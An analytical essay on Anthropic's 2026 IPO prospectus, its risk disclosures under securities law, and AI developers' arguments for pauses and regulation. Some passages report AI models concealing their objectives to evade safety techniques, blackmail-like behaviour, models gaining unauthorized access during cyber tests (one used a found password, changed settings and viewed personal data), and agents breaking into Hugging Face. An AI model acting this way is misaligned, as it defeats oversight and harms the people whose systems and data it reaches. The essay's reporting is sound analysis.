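Much of what an AI developer writes about danger is opinion, such as a belief that its safeguards are adequate. The leading case on opinions in a registration statement is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and investors sued.

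The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it does not hold the opinion, or if it leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion in a way that misleads investors. For instance, if a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors may assume that it consulted a lawyer, and the statement could mislead them if it never did or if its lawyers disagreed. A company does not have to report every doubt, though. In the Court's example, it could leave out the objection of one junior lawyer whom six senior colleagues had overruled.

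An AI developer that wrote "we believe our models pose little risk" in a prospectus would have to consider who inside the company disagreed. Hubinger, the head of Anthropic's alignment science team, had publicly put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argued that if Anthropic's prospectus played down the risk, a current employee would be on record contradicting it. Anthropic instead wrote that people inside the company were worried, which was safer.

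A warning can also mislead, even if it is literally true, by describing a risk as only a possibility after the harm has happened. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle an SEC complaint about such a warning. The SEC alleged that Facebook had told investors that someone might misuse its users' data, although it had known for more than two years that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so.

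Courts disagree about how far this principle goes. The federal appeals court that covers California and other western states allowed investors to pursue such claims against Google's parent company in 2021 and against Facebook in 2023. The appeals court that covers Ohio and neighboring states had been much more skeptical, reasoning that a warning about the future is not a statement about the present. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. Investors brought those lawsuits under a general anti-fraud rule that requires proof of intent or recklessness. Section 11 requires neither, so a company making its first offering has more reason to check whether any risk it describes as possible has already occurred.

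### Anthropic's October filing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that risk factors filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages. The share by word count is similar, at 69,800 of about 240,000 words, according to Chakravorti's *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026).

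SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, used 38 of more than 250 pages for its own risk factors, Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press reported. Risk factors took up about 28% of Anthropic's document and at most 15% of SpaceX's. These shares don't measure how dangerous each company considers its AI, because Anthropic's list also covers matters such as its unusual system of share classes, its reliance on a few large customers and its long contracts for computing power. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Comparing how the two companies describe the same danger, such as a model acting against its operators' wishes, would be more informative than comparing page counts.

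Anthropic went further, warning that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused it or gave it a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also doubted whether the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. A serious accident at another developer could hurt Anthropic too, by turning the public against AI and prompting strict new rules.

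On loss of control, Anthropic wrote that AI systems might cause large-scale harm without human intervention because of misalignment, badly specified goals or a tendency to preserve themselves. It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well their aims match its own "may decline". It also warned that it might lose visibility into parts of its operations because Claude was doing a growing share of its programming and research, including safety research. A misaligned model used inside the company could therefore damage the work intended to detect misalignment.

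The warnings about self-improvement follow from this. According to Ortutay, Anthropic told investors that AI helping to develop AI could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Anthropic also acknowledged a conflict that Mills (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The company's success depends on having the best models, but those models may improve faster than it can develop and test safety measures for them.

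Anthropic described several risks as having already happened. ABC News quotes the company as writing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Anthropic told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail, and that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one incident a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and looked at a person's personal information.

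Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is compatible with its September finding that one of them was reckless in pursuing its task, but an investor who read only the statement would probably have been more reassured than one who also read the finding.

### Whether the filing plays down the danger

Most journalists treated the warnings as unusually alarming, but Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated misalignment mostly as a routine problem, and understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

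The main passage on existential risk, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", supports his point about the wording. An investor learns from it that some people are worried, but not who they are or how likely they think a catastrophe is. Nolan reports that Amodei, the chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and a sentence saying so would have been shorter and much more frightening.

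The wording is probably cautious for legal reasons. A probability would be hard to justify in court, and it would be Amodei's personal estimate, whereas a prospectus states the position of the whole company. By mentioning concerns inside the company, Anthropic also reduced the risk of a claim under *Omnicare* that it had hidden them. So the filing can be franker than any earlier prospectus but still milder than what the company's leaders say elsewhere.

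Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan was "closing the loop", by which he meant recursive self-improvement, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. Legal caution explains this less well. Item 105 requires a company to warn that it may fall behind competitors, but nothing requires it to make recursive self-improvement central to its plans. In October, Anthropic told investors that its success depended on this technology, which it had told the public in June might make AI harder to control.

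The two statements are compatible, since a company can need something it considers dangerous. They differ in emphasis, as one would expect from a company with several audiences. Anthropic's plan also appears to stop short of recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. In its first amendment, the company wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design and develop frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that became technically possible. It was considering a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy that would keep people in control of the process.

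### Three versions of one passage

Companies normally amend a registration statement several times before it takes effect. Anthropic filed amendments on 2, 10 and 17 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared how the October filing and the first two amendments described the acceleration of Anthropic's research. The table shows what changed.

| Date of filing | Would Anthropic notice an acceleration? | Had it met the AI research threshold? |
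|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It "may not identify" one until afterwards | It did not say that it might soon do so |
| 2 November | It had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards, and might fail to again | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| 10 November | As on 2 November | It had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

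The threshold is AI progress at double its earlier rate, which a company can meet while people still direct all of its research. Some readers took the second version to mean something more dramatic. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, said in its headline that Anthropic was warning of imminent recursive self-improvement.

Securities law is a good explanation for these edits, but this is an inference, because Anthropic has not said why it made them. If the company knew in October that it had once missed an acceleration, the original warning made a past event sound hypothetical, and the amendment corrected this. After Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold, the phrase "may imminently meet" would have had the same problem. Liability under Section 11 depends on the wording of a registration statement when it takes effect, so a company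 that corrects a draft before then avoids that liability for the earlier wording.

Outsiders don't know what prompted the first correction. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, explains that a first amendment usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts, and that this one updated the accounts. It could also have answered comments. The SEC publishes its correspondence with a company no sooner than 20 business days after finishing its review, so any letters about the passage should become public in mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

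The evaluator METR may also have influenced the timing. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR had examined internal data and interviewed staff from mid-August until late October. On 5 November, three days after the first amendment, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic had reviewed METR's material for confidential information, so it probably knew the broad conclusion in advance. A prospectus that described an unnoticed acceleration as merely possible would have looked bad beside that report.

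A more cynical explanation is that Anthropic made the claim stronger each time to excite investors. The amendment of 10 November was also the first to give a price range for the shares, and press coverage of a threshold in AI research could have attracted buyers. But a company that wanted attention would probably have put the news in a press release or near the front of the prospectus. Anthropic put it among the risk factors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Publicity rules may have discouraged an announcement, since a press release about extraordinary progress could have looked like an attempt to sell shares. However, these rules did not stop Anthropic from releasing a new model the day before the amendment.

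The change of 10 November reported a new determination, so the legal explanation does not mean that the company's view stayed the same while its lawyers adjusted the wording. Anthropic may have received more data, finished an analysis already under way, or been unwilling to contradict METR. The filings cannot show which of these mattered most.

### The system card of 9 November

One day before the second amendment, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In the passage Zinner quotes, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also said the model did not seem close to being able to replace its research staff. In the amendment the next day, Anthropic appeared to contradict this by saying that it had met the threshold.

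Both statements can be true because the card is about one finished model, while a forecast can also meet the threshold. Suppose progress on the invented capability index was previously 10 points a year. The newest model extends a recent trend of 18 points a year, so the observed acceleration is 1.8, below the threshold. But if the company has good reason to expect its next models to gain 22 points a year, the expected acceleration is 2.2, which meets the threshold even though no existing model shows a doubling. Anthropic also told investors that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators, which show a change only after it has happened.

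Still, the two documents gave different impressions. Anyone who read only the system card would have thought the company was below the threshold, with some uncertainty. The card promised more information soon about overall trends in acceleration, but customers and policymakers had no obvious reason to look for it in a share prospectus. It is also hard to believe that Anthropic was still far from a decision on 9 November. The card could have prevented most of the confusion with a sentence explaining that the company was separately considering whether expected progress met the threshold.

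On 10 November Anthropic also removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. This may have been another legal precaution, because under *Omnicare* an unqualified reassurance about current models could have misled investors if Anthropic's own assessment of its newest model was uncertain. The new wording still made clear that Anthropic had based the decision on expected progress rather than on observations of existing models.

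Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It said that it was still assessing the data and the implications. The measures its policy plans at this threshold include recording critical development work, using AI to search those records for security threats from people or AI systems, and systematically testing its models' alignment. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. Meeting the threshold therefore leads to more monitoring and reporting, but does not require Anthropic to stop developing stronger models.

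### The result of the offering

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. At the midpoint, the offering would have raised about $61 billion. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, kept those terms.

Demand turned out to be higher. Anthropic went public on 19 November after selling 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week, according to Thomas Terrats in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Fortune, December 2026), but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth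 rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026).

The warnings did not prevent a successful sale, but the price does not show whether investors ignored them, worried about them or found them attractive. Anthropic had no public share price before it published the warnings, so there is no earlier price to compare. The amendments also contained other news that could have changed investors' minds that week. The first one reported that quarterly revenue had risen from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, that an operating profit had turned into a loss of $567 million, and that the company had agreed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing.

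The first-day rise is also weak evidence. Underwriters usually price new shares a little low to make sure they sell, and by Ritter's long-running count, US offerings since 1980 have risen an average of about 19% on their first day. Later movements are just as hard to interpret. Between late November and 4 December, the price rose from below $83 to around $120, while the warnings in the prospectus stayed the same.

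Share prices would be a poor measure of extinction risk even with perfect data. If an investor sees a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, that belief is no reason to prefer shares in a supermarket chain to shares in Anthropic, because both would be worthless to the investor if it happened. The choice depends only on how the shares would perform if people survive. A greater chance of extinction might persuade the investor to save less, but it wouldn't change which shares to buy. An investor who expects a smaller disaster, such as an accident that leads governments to close AI companies, does have a reason to avoid Anthropic. A share price combines these beliefs with expectations about sales, competition and interest rates.

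### Securities disclosure as a way to oversee AI

Anthropic's prospectus included information that the company might not otherwise have published then, including its decision about its own threshold. Securities law can therefore look like an attractive way to oversee AI developers. It already exists, applies to every company that sells shares to the US public, and punishes misleading statements more reliably than most AI policies do. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research, speaking to the Associated Press, praised US markets for requiring companies to explain their risks very clearly.

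Securities law protects investors, and Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, points out that the prospectus covers how AI could harm Anthropic's shareholders but not how Anthropic's products could harm everyone else. He proposes that the company also publish a "Public Risk Statement" explaining who checks the work of AI systems and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule them. He argues that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation already commits it to considering the people it affects. His own register of AI harms has 103 entries, and he found that the prospectus mentions excessive reliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

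Anthropic could reasonably object to parts of this proposal. One of Chakravorti's examples is a Dutch scandal, which predates Claude, in which a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged people. A company's statement would have to focus on harms that its own products cause or might cause. A voluntary document would also fall outside Section 11, so it would lack the legal pressure that makes companies word a prospectus carefully. If Congress added similar liability, companies would probably respond with the same long, cautious lists.

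Disclosure to investors can still change how companies treat other people. In 2010 Congress required mining companies to include their safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already public elsewhere. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), by Hans Christensen and colleagues, compared mines whose owners were subject to the requirement with mines whose owners were not, and found that it reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by about 13%. The result is encouraging, but the mining companies were reporting violations counted by government inspectors. No inspector counts misaligned models, so an AI company would mostly be reporting its own judgments.

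The SEC is also poorly placed to check those judgments. Its staff are lawyers and accountants. They can ask whether a company has described a risk clearly, but they would need different expertise to judge its estimates of AI progress.

The legal pressure is also strongest at the time of the offering. Once a company has been public for a while, its regular reports still include risk factors, but Section 11 applies only when it registers more shares for sale. In other lawsuits, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness, and the company can now use the safe harbor for forecasts. US companies also have no general duty to announce every important fact immediately. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that staying silent does not violate the main anti-fraud rule unless the silence makes something else the company said misleading. If Anthropic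 had crossed its threshold a year after the offering, it might have had much more freedom to decide when to tell investors.

The SEC could fill this gap by setting a deadline for public companies to report that a model has crossed a capability threshold. It has had a similar rule for cyberattacks since 2023, which gives companies four business days to report an attack after deciding that it is material. But a company that writes its own thresholds could avoid the duty by making them vaguer or removing them, and the rule would not apply to developers that remain private or list their shares only abroad. At a company as large as Google's parent, a development that matters greatly to the public might also be too small a part of the business to count as material.

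The most basic objection is that risk factors do not bind anyone. A company can warn that its models may improve faster than its safety measures, then let that happen. The warning may even protect the company, because investors will find it harder to complain that they did not know. It offers no such protection against people who bought no shares and agreed to nothing, and it may help them prove that the company knew of a danger. Chakravorti notes that one of Anthropic's own risk factors is that people who sue the company could cite its public statements about the dangers of AI.

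Section 11 requires a company to be truthful about its intentions when it sells the shares. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it did not intend to let Claude develop frontier models without effective human oversight. Investors could sue if Anthropic already planned to do so, but if it changes its mind next year because a rival is ahead, the statement will still have been true when Anthropic made it.

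## How developers use their findings to argue for regulation

A law could make a developer keep its commitments even after a rival pulls ahead, whereas a risk factor in a prospectus cannot. During 2026 the heads of the leading US developers cited their own companies' findings when they asked for such laws or for international limits. Critics replied that the companies wanted rules that would hurt their competitors more than themselves.

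### The June proposal for a pause

In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark used figures about Anthropic's own research to argue for international action. They argued that the trends in those figures could lead to recursive self-improvement and a loss of human control, so more time to prepare would help. But if only careful companies slowed down, careless ones could catch up, so developers would have to slow down together.

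Anthropic's figures support only the start of this argument. Favaro and Clark thought the evidence pointed to a future in which AI automates much of its own development while people still choose the direction. The risk of losing control comes mostly from AI that builds its successors alone, and they could not show that such AI was coming. A reader can therefore accept every number in the essay and doubt that anyone will need a pause. The proposal is still reasonable, because governments that waited for proof might have no time left to negotiate.

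Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, which is less than the industrywide pause that Nolan reported Anthropic was urging. They set demanding conditions for using that option. Several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic left open what would start a pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes.

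Checking that labs had paused would be difficult, because a company can hide a training run more easily than a country can hide a missile silo. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two labs each value a joint pause at 3 and a race at 1. If one pauses while the other continues, the one that pauses gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each lab does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.

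Suppose inspectors catch a cheating lab with probability p, and the race then resumes. Cheating is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 on average, or 4 − 3p. Pausing honestly is worth 3, so cheating is worth less than pausing if p is above one-third. Inspections have to be better when a lab believes more is at stake. If continuing alone is worth 10, because the winner would keep its lead for good, inspectors must catch more than 78% of cheats.

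Anthropic expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. It did not promise to pause alone. Favaro and Clark conceded that a lone pause could begin at once, but they thought it would mostly change which company was in the lead. Anthropic firmly promised only to study how to verify a pause and to organize discussions about it. Since nobody could yet verify a pause, its conditional offer did not require it to slow down.

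### The pledge Anthropic dropped in February

Anthropic had previously made a stronger pledge, to stop if it could not keep the risks acceptable, but that pledge was weaker than it looked. GovAI points out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many readers missed this, and Anthropic did not correct them.

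Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the company's existing safeguards but moved some tougher measures, such as security strong enough to stop hostile governments from stealing its models, to its recommendations for the whole industry. It called the company's new published safety goals "not hard commitments".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone", Nolan reported. The company also blamed politics, saying that safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level", according to Firstpost. A board member wrote that Anthropic wanted more flexibility than "tying [ourselves] to the mast" would allow, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

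Kaplan's reasoning is strongest if rivals would ignore a pause and take Anthropic's customers and researchers. He was probably right that stopping alone would not have made rivals stop, but "anyone" was too strong, because a pause might have influenced other people. GovAI argued that it would have been a credible signal of serious danger and could have pushed governments to act, whereas a report that admits an unacceptable risk and then defends the release will cause much less alarm.

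Critics objected that Anthropic had replaced a limit with disclosure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was giving up on hard commitments and would now proceed whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. Like GovAI, he still gave the company credit for honesty.

The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could force an expensive delay. In November 2026, nine months after removing most of that disincentive, the company declared that it had met its AI research threshold. The change may therefore have made Anthropic more candid, though admitting that a model had crossed a threshold now had fewer consequences.

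Version 3.0 still included some conditional promises. If Anthropic had a model past the AI research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay the model until it could make a strong argument that the model was safe. If all competitors with such models had good precautions, Anthropic would match them. But the leading US developers are usually only months apart and keep much of their work secret, so Anthropic may never have the evidence that would trigger either promise.

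Anthropic has argued that no company can safely slow down alone. GovAI concluded that if this is right, Anthropic should push hard for regulation, and that its efforts in early 2026 seemed to fall short of that.

### From the employees' letter to a speed limit

Anthropic asked lawmakers for more over the course of the year. In January, Amodei thought they should begin by requiring transparency, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In June, the company's legislative framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, added requests for regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

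On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026).

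The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the letter had support from company leaders as well as other employees. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but said only that the world would need to slow AI progress "at some point in the future". Employees and companies could all support the letter because it did not call for anyone to slow down yet.

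Amodei asked for that on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

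In its system card that month, however, Anthropic judged that its newest model was speeding up the company's research only in line with existing trends. Both statements can be true, because the trend may have been steep and Amodei was writing about the whole industry. Still, few readers of the card would have guessed that the chief executive thought progress had sped up so sharply. Amodei also called this acceleration recursive self-improvement and wrote that it was beginning, using the term more loosely than Favaro and Clark did.

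He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 models were capable enough for that research, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, then common standards and speed limits across democratic countries, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as one was possible. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever its rivals did.

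Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. ABC News, however, reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. According to Saunders (2026) in *AIPolitics 29*, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, told Amodei to "go ahead" and stop pretending to need permission.

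Sacks was right that any company could slow down alone, but US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei had acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need the government's help for legal reasons. Saunders noted that Congress had already drafted the kind of antitrust bill the companies wanted, but that the House was due to vote that week on who pays for electrical substations instead.

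On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law, as Parekh (2026) summarizes it in *AI*, would require companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally. It would allow the government or licensed testers to block training as well as release. It would also require a company to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.

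Anthropic immediately adopted some measures, which Amodei described as experiments. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, though it could use the model for safety work during that time. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse.

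| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or Amodei wanted for everyone | What Anthropic would do regardless of rivals |
|---|---|---|
| February | Outside bodies that judge every leading developer's case for safety | Keep existing safeguards, publish goals and risk reports |
| June | The option of a verifiable pause in several countries | Study verification and organize discussions |
| September | Evaluators inside every leading company, common speed limits, talks with authoritarian governments | Admit evaluators |
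| November | A law with power to block training and a wait of 60 to 90 days | Wait 14 days, delay the next model's training, hold back new releases |

Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Six months earlier, Favaro and Clark had written that having the option to pause temporarily would be good for the world. Amodei was rejecting a pause as current policy, while Favaro and Clark were asking for the means to pause later, but policymakers could reasonably wonder which the company wanted.

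Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait far too short. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI would go through six more generations once recursive self-improvement took off. The waits would then total 84 days. Under the proposed law they would total 360 to 540 days, close to the lower end of the year or two that Amodei had said would help. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because developers would spend part of each wait on work they would have done anyway.

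### OpenAI's proposals since 2023

OpenAI's leaders had suggested something similar much earlier. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. Within a week, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. They also raised the idea of limiting how fast frontier AI could advance each year, and wanted regulators to leave smaller projects alone.

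OpenAI was less enthusiastic about specific rules. In 2024 it opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks, arguing that Congress should address those risks. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. In June 2026 the company again called for international oversight, proposing a body that could slow development.

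A company that supports general rules for the future but opposes specific ones now may be insincere, may dislike a particular bill, or may have changed its mind. Anthropic's record is somewhat better on this point. It endorsed California's 2025 transparency law before the legislature passed it, although the law mostly required what Anthropic already did.

Altman and Brockman published new proposals on the same day as Amodei's November essay, calling for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). They worried that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it shared human aims. Under the proposals, developers would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Reece concluded that Amodei cared more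 about how fast AI advances, and OpenAI's leaders about how far it gets ahead of people.

### The regulatory-capture argument

Sacks gave a cynical explanation for all this. In October 2025, he had accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules for its own benefit. The company denies it. He made the same charge against Amodei's November plan, AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

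1. The proposed rules would cost Anthropic's rivals more than they cost Anthropic.
2. They would cover small rivals that pose little danger.
3. They would hardly slow Anthropic down.
4. A company that asks for rules with these effects does so because of them.
5. Therefore Anthropic's warnings are a way to gain an advantage, and lawmakers should not act on them.

Rules tend to favor big companies when the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a law costs every covered developer $50 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in one quarter of 2026, so it would pay less than 0.1% of its yearly sales. A start-up with yearly sales of $200 million would pay 25%.

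Whether start-ups would have to pay depends on whom the rules cover. Anthropic wrote in its February policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said the same. But on 17 October, Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

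His objection to the number is good. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so reaching 10²⁵ operations takes roughly 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, a well-funded start-up can afford the total of about $14 million, and the price will probably fall. Lawmakers could fix this by raising the limit over time or by exempting companies with low revenue, as California does for many of its requirements. Amodei's November plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier, which resolves the objection if Congress defines the frontier sensibly.

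Regulation that exempts start-ups could still benefit Anthropic commercially, because its main competitors are large. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

How much a limit hurts the leading company depends on the type of limit. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If each has to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, the leader stays three months ahead. If instead no company may pass a certain level of capability before July, and the leader reaches that level in January and the follower in April, both have to wait until July and the lead disappears. OpenAI's limits on capability would therefore threaten a leader more than Amodei's waiting period would.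 A waiting period would still hurt the leader somewhat, because the company with the best model for research would gain the most from using it immediately.

The rules Anthropic supports would also favor it over some foreign and open-weight competitors. Amodei wants strict controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on rivals that train models on Claude's answers. Willison noted that Anthropic did not sign a July letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download, though the company said it had never advocated banning them. Amodei has security reasons for these positions, but they are also the ones that most clearly help Anthropic's business.

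However, rules that bind only some countries could hurt Anthropic. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that tighter Western regulation could let competitors elsewhere grow faster. Like other risk factors, the warning deserves some weight but not much.

The delays that Anthropic adopted in November suggest that it will accept some disadvantage, since six weeks matter in such a close race and its promise to hold back releases could lose it sales. But Parekh reports that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Although the rise may have had other causes, it gives no sign that shareholders expected the slowdown to lose them much money.

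So the capture argument is partly right about who would benefit. Like the marketing charge, it is much weaker about motives, because self-interest does not rule out sincerity. Even if Anthropic acted purely out of self-interest, the danger could be real and the rules worth having. Some critics who distrust the companies want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that no rules were needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

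### The political price

If developers issued warnings simply to win favorable rules, the warnings had not worked well by the end of 2026. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for the November plan outside Anthropic. The company had told investors in its prospectus that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Nolan adds that the company listed its dispute with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation among the risks.

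In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that threatened its business with the military and defense contractors. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the designation came after Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials said they had no interest in either use but objected to a supplier restricting lawful uses of a product. In an internal message that leaked in March, Amodei attributed the administration's hostility partly to the company's support for AI regulation. He later apologized for the message's tone.

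It is therefore unclear whether the designation shows that warning the public hurts a developer. The immediate dispute was over contract terms, and Anthropic might have avoided it by accepting the Pentagon's conditions while continuing to warn about loss of control. But if Amodei was right about the underlying hostility, a company that had never asked for regulation might have gotten a better deal. The dispute also won Anthropic sympathy. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist similar pressure.

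Developers may benefit more from advocating regulation in future. Amodei wrote that the White House had since backed industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators in the Accord on Super Intelligence. Parekh points out that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. A company that expects regulation anyway has a reason to help write it, even if the current administration penalizes it for trying.

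### Sincere belief and self-interest

The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers wanted less competition. At an AI company, the same person can have both motives. An executive who wants to slow down but fears losing to a less careful rival will prefer a rule that binds everyone, because it removes both the danger and the commercial penalty for slowing down.

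Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good, which he calls a "Race to the Top", makes the two motives especially hard to separate. He asks researchers who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. He believes this works better when Anthropic is ahead. Anyone who accepts this theory will think that rules protecting Anthropic's lead also protect the public, and may not notice if that stops being true.

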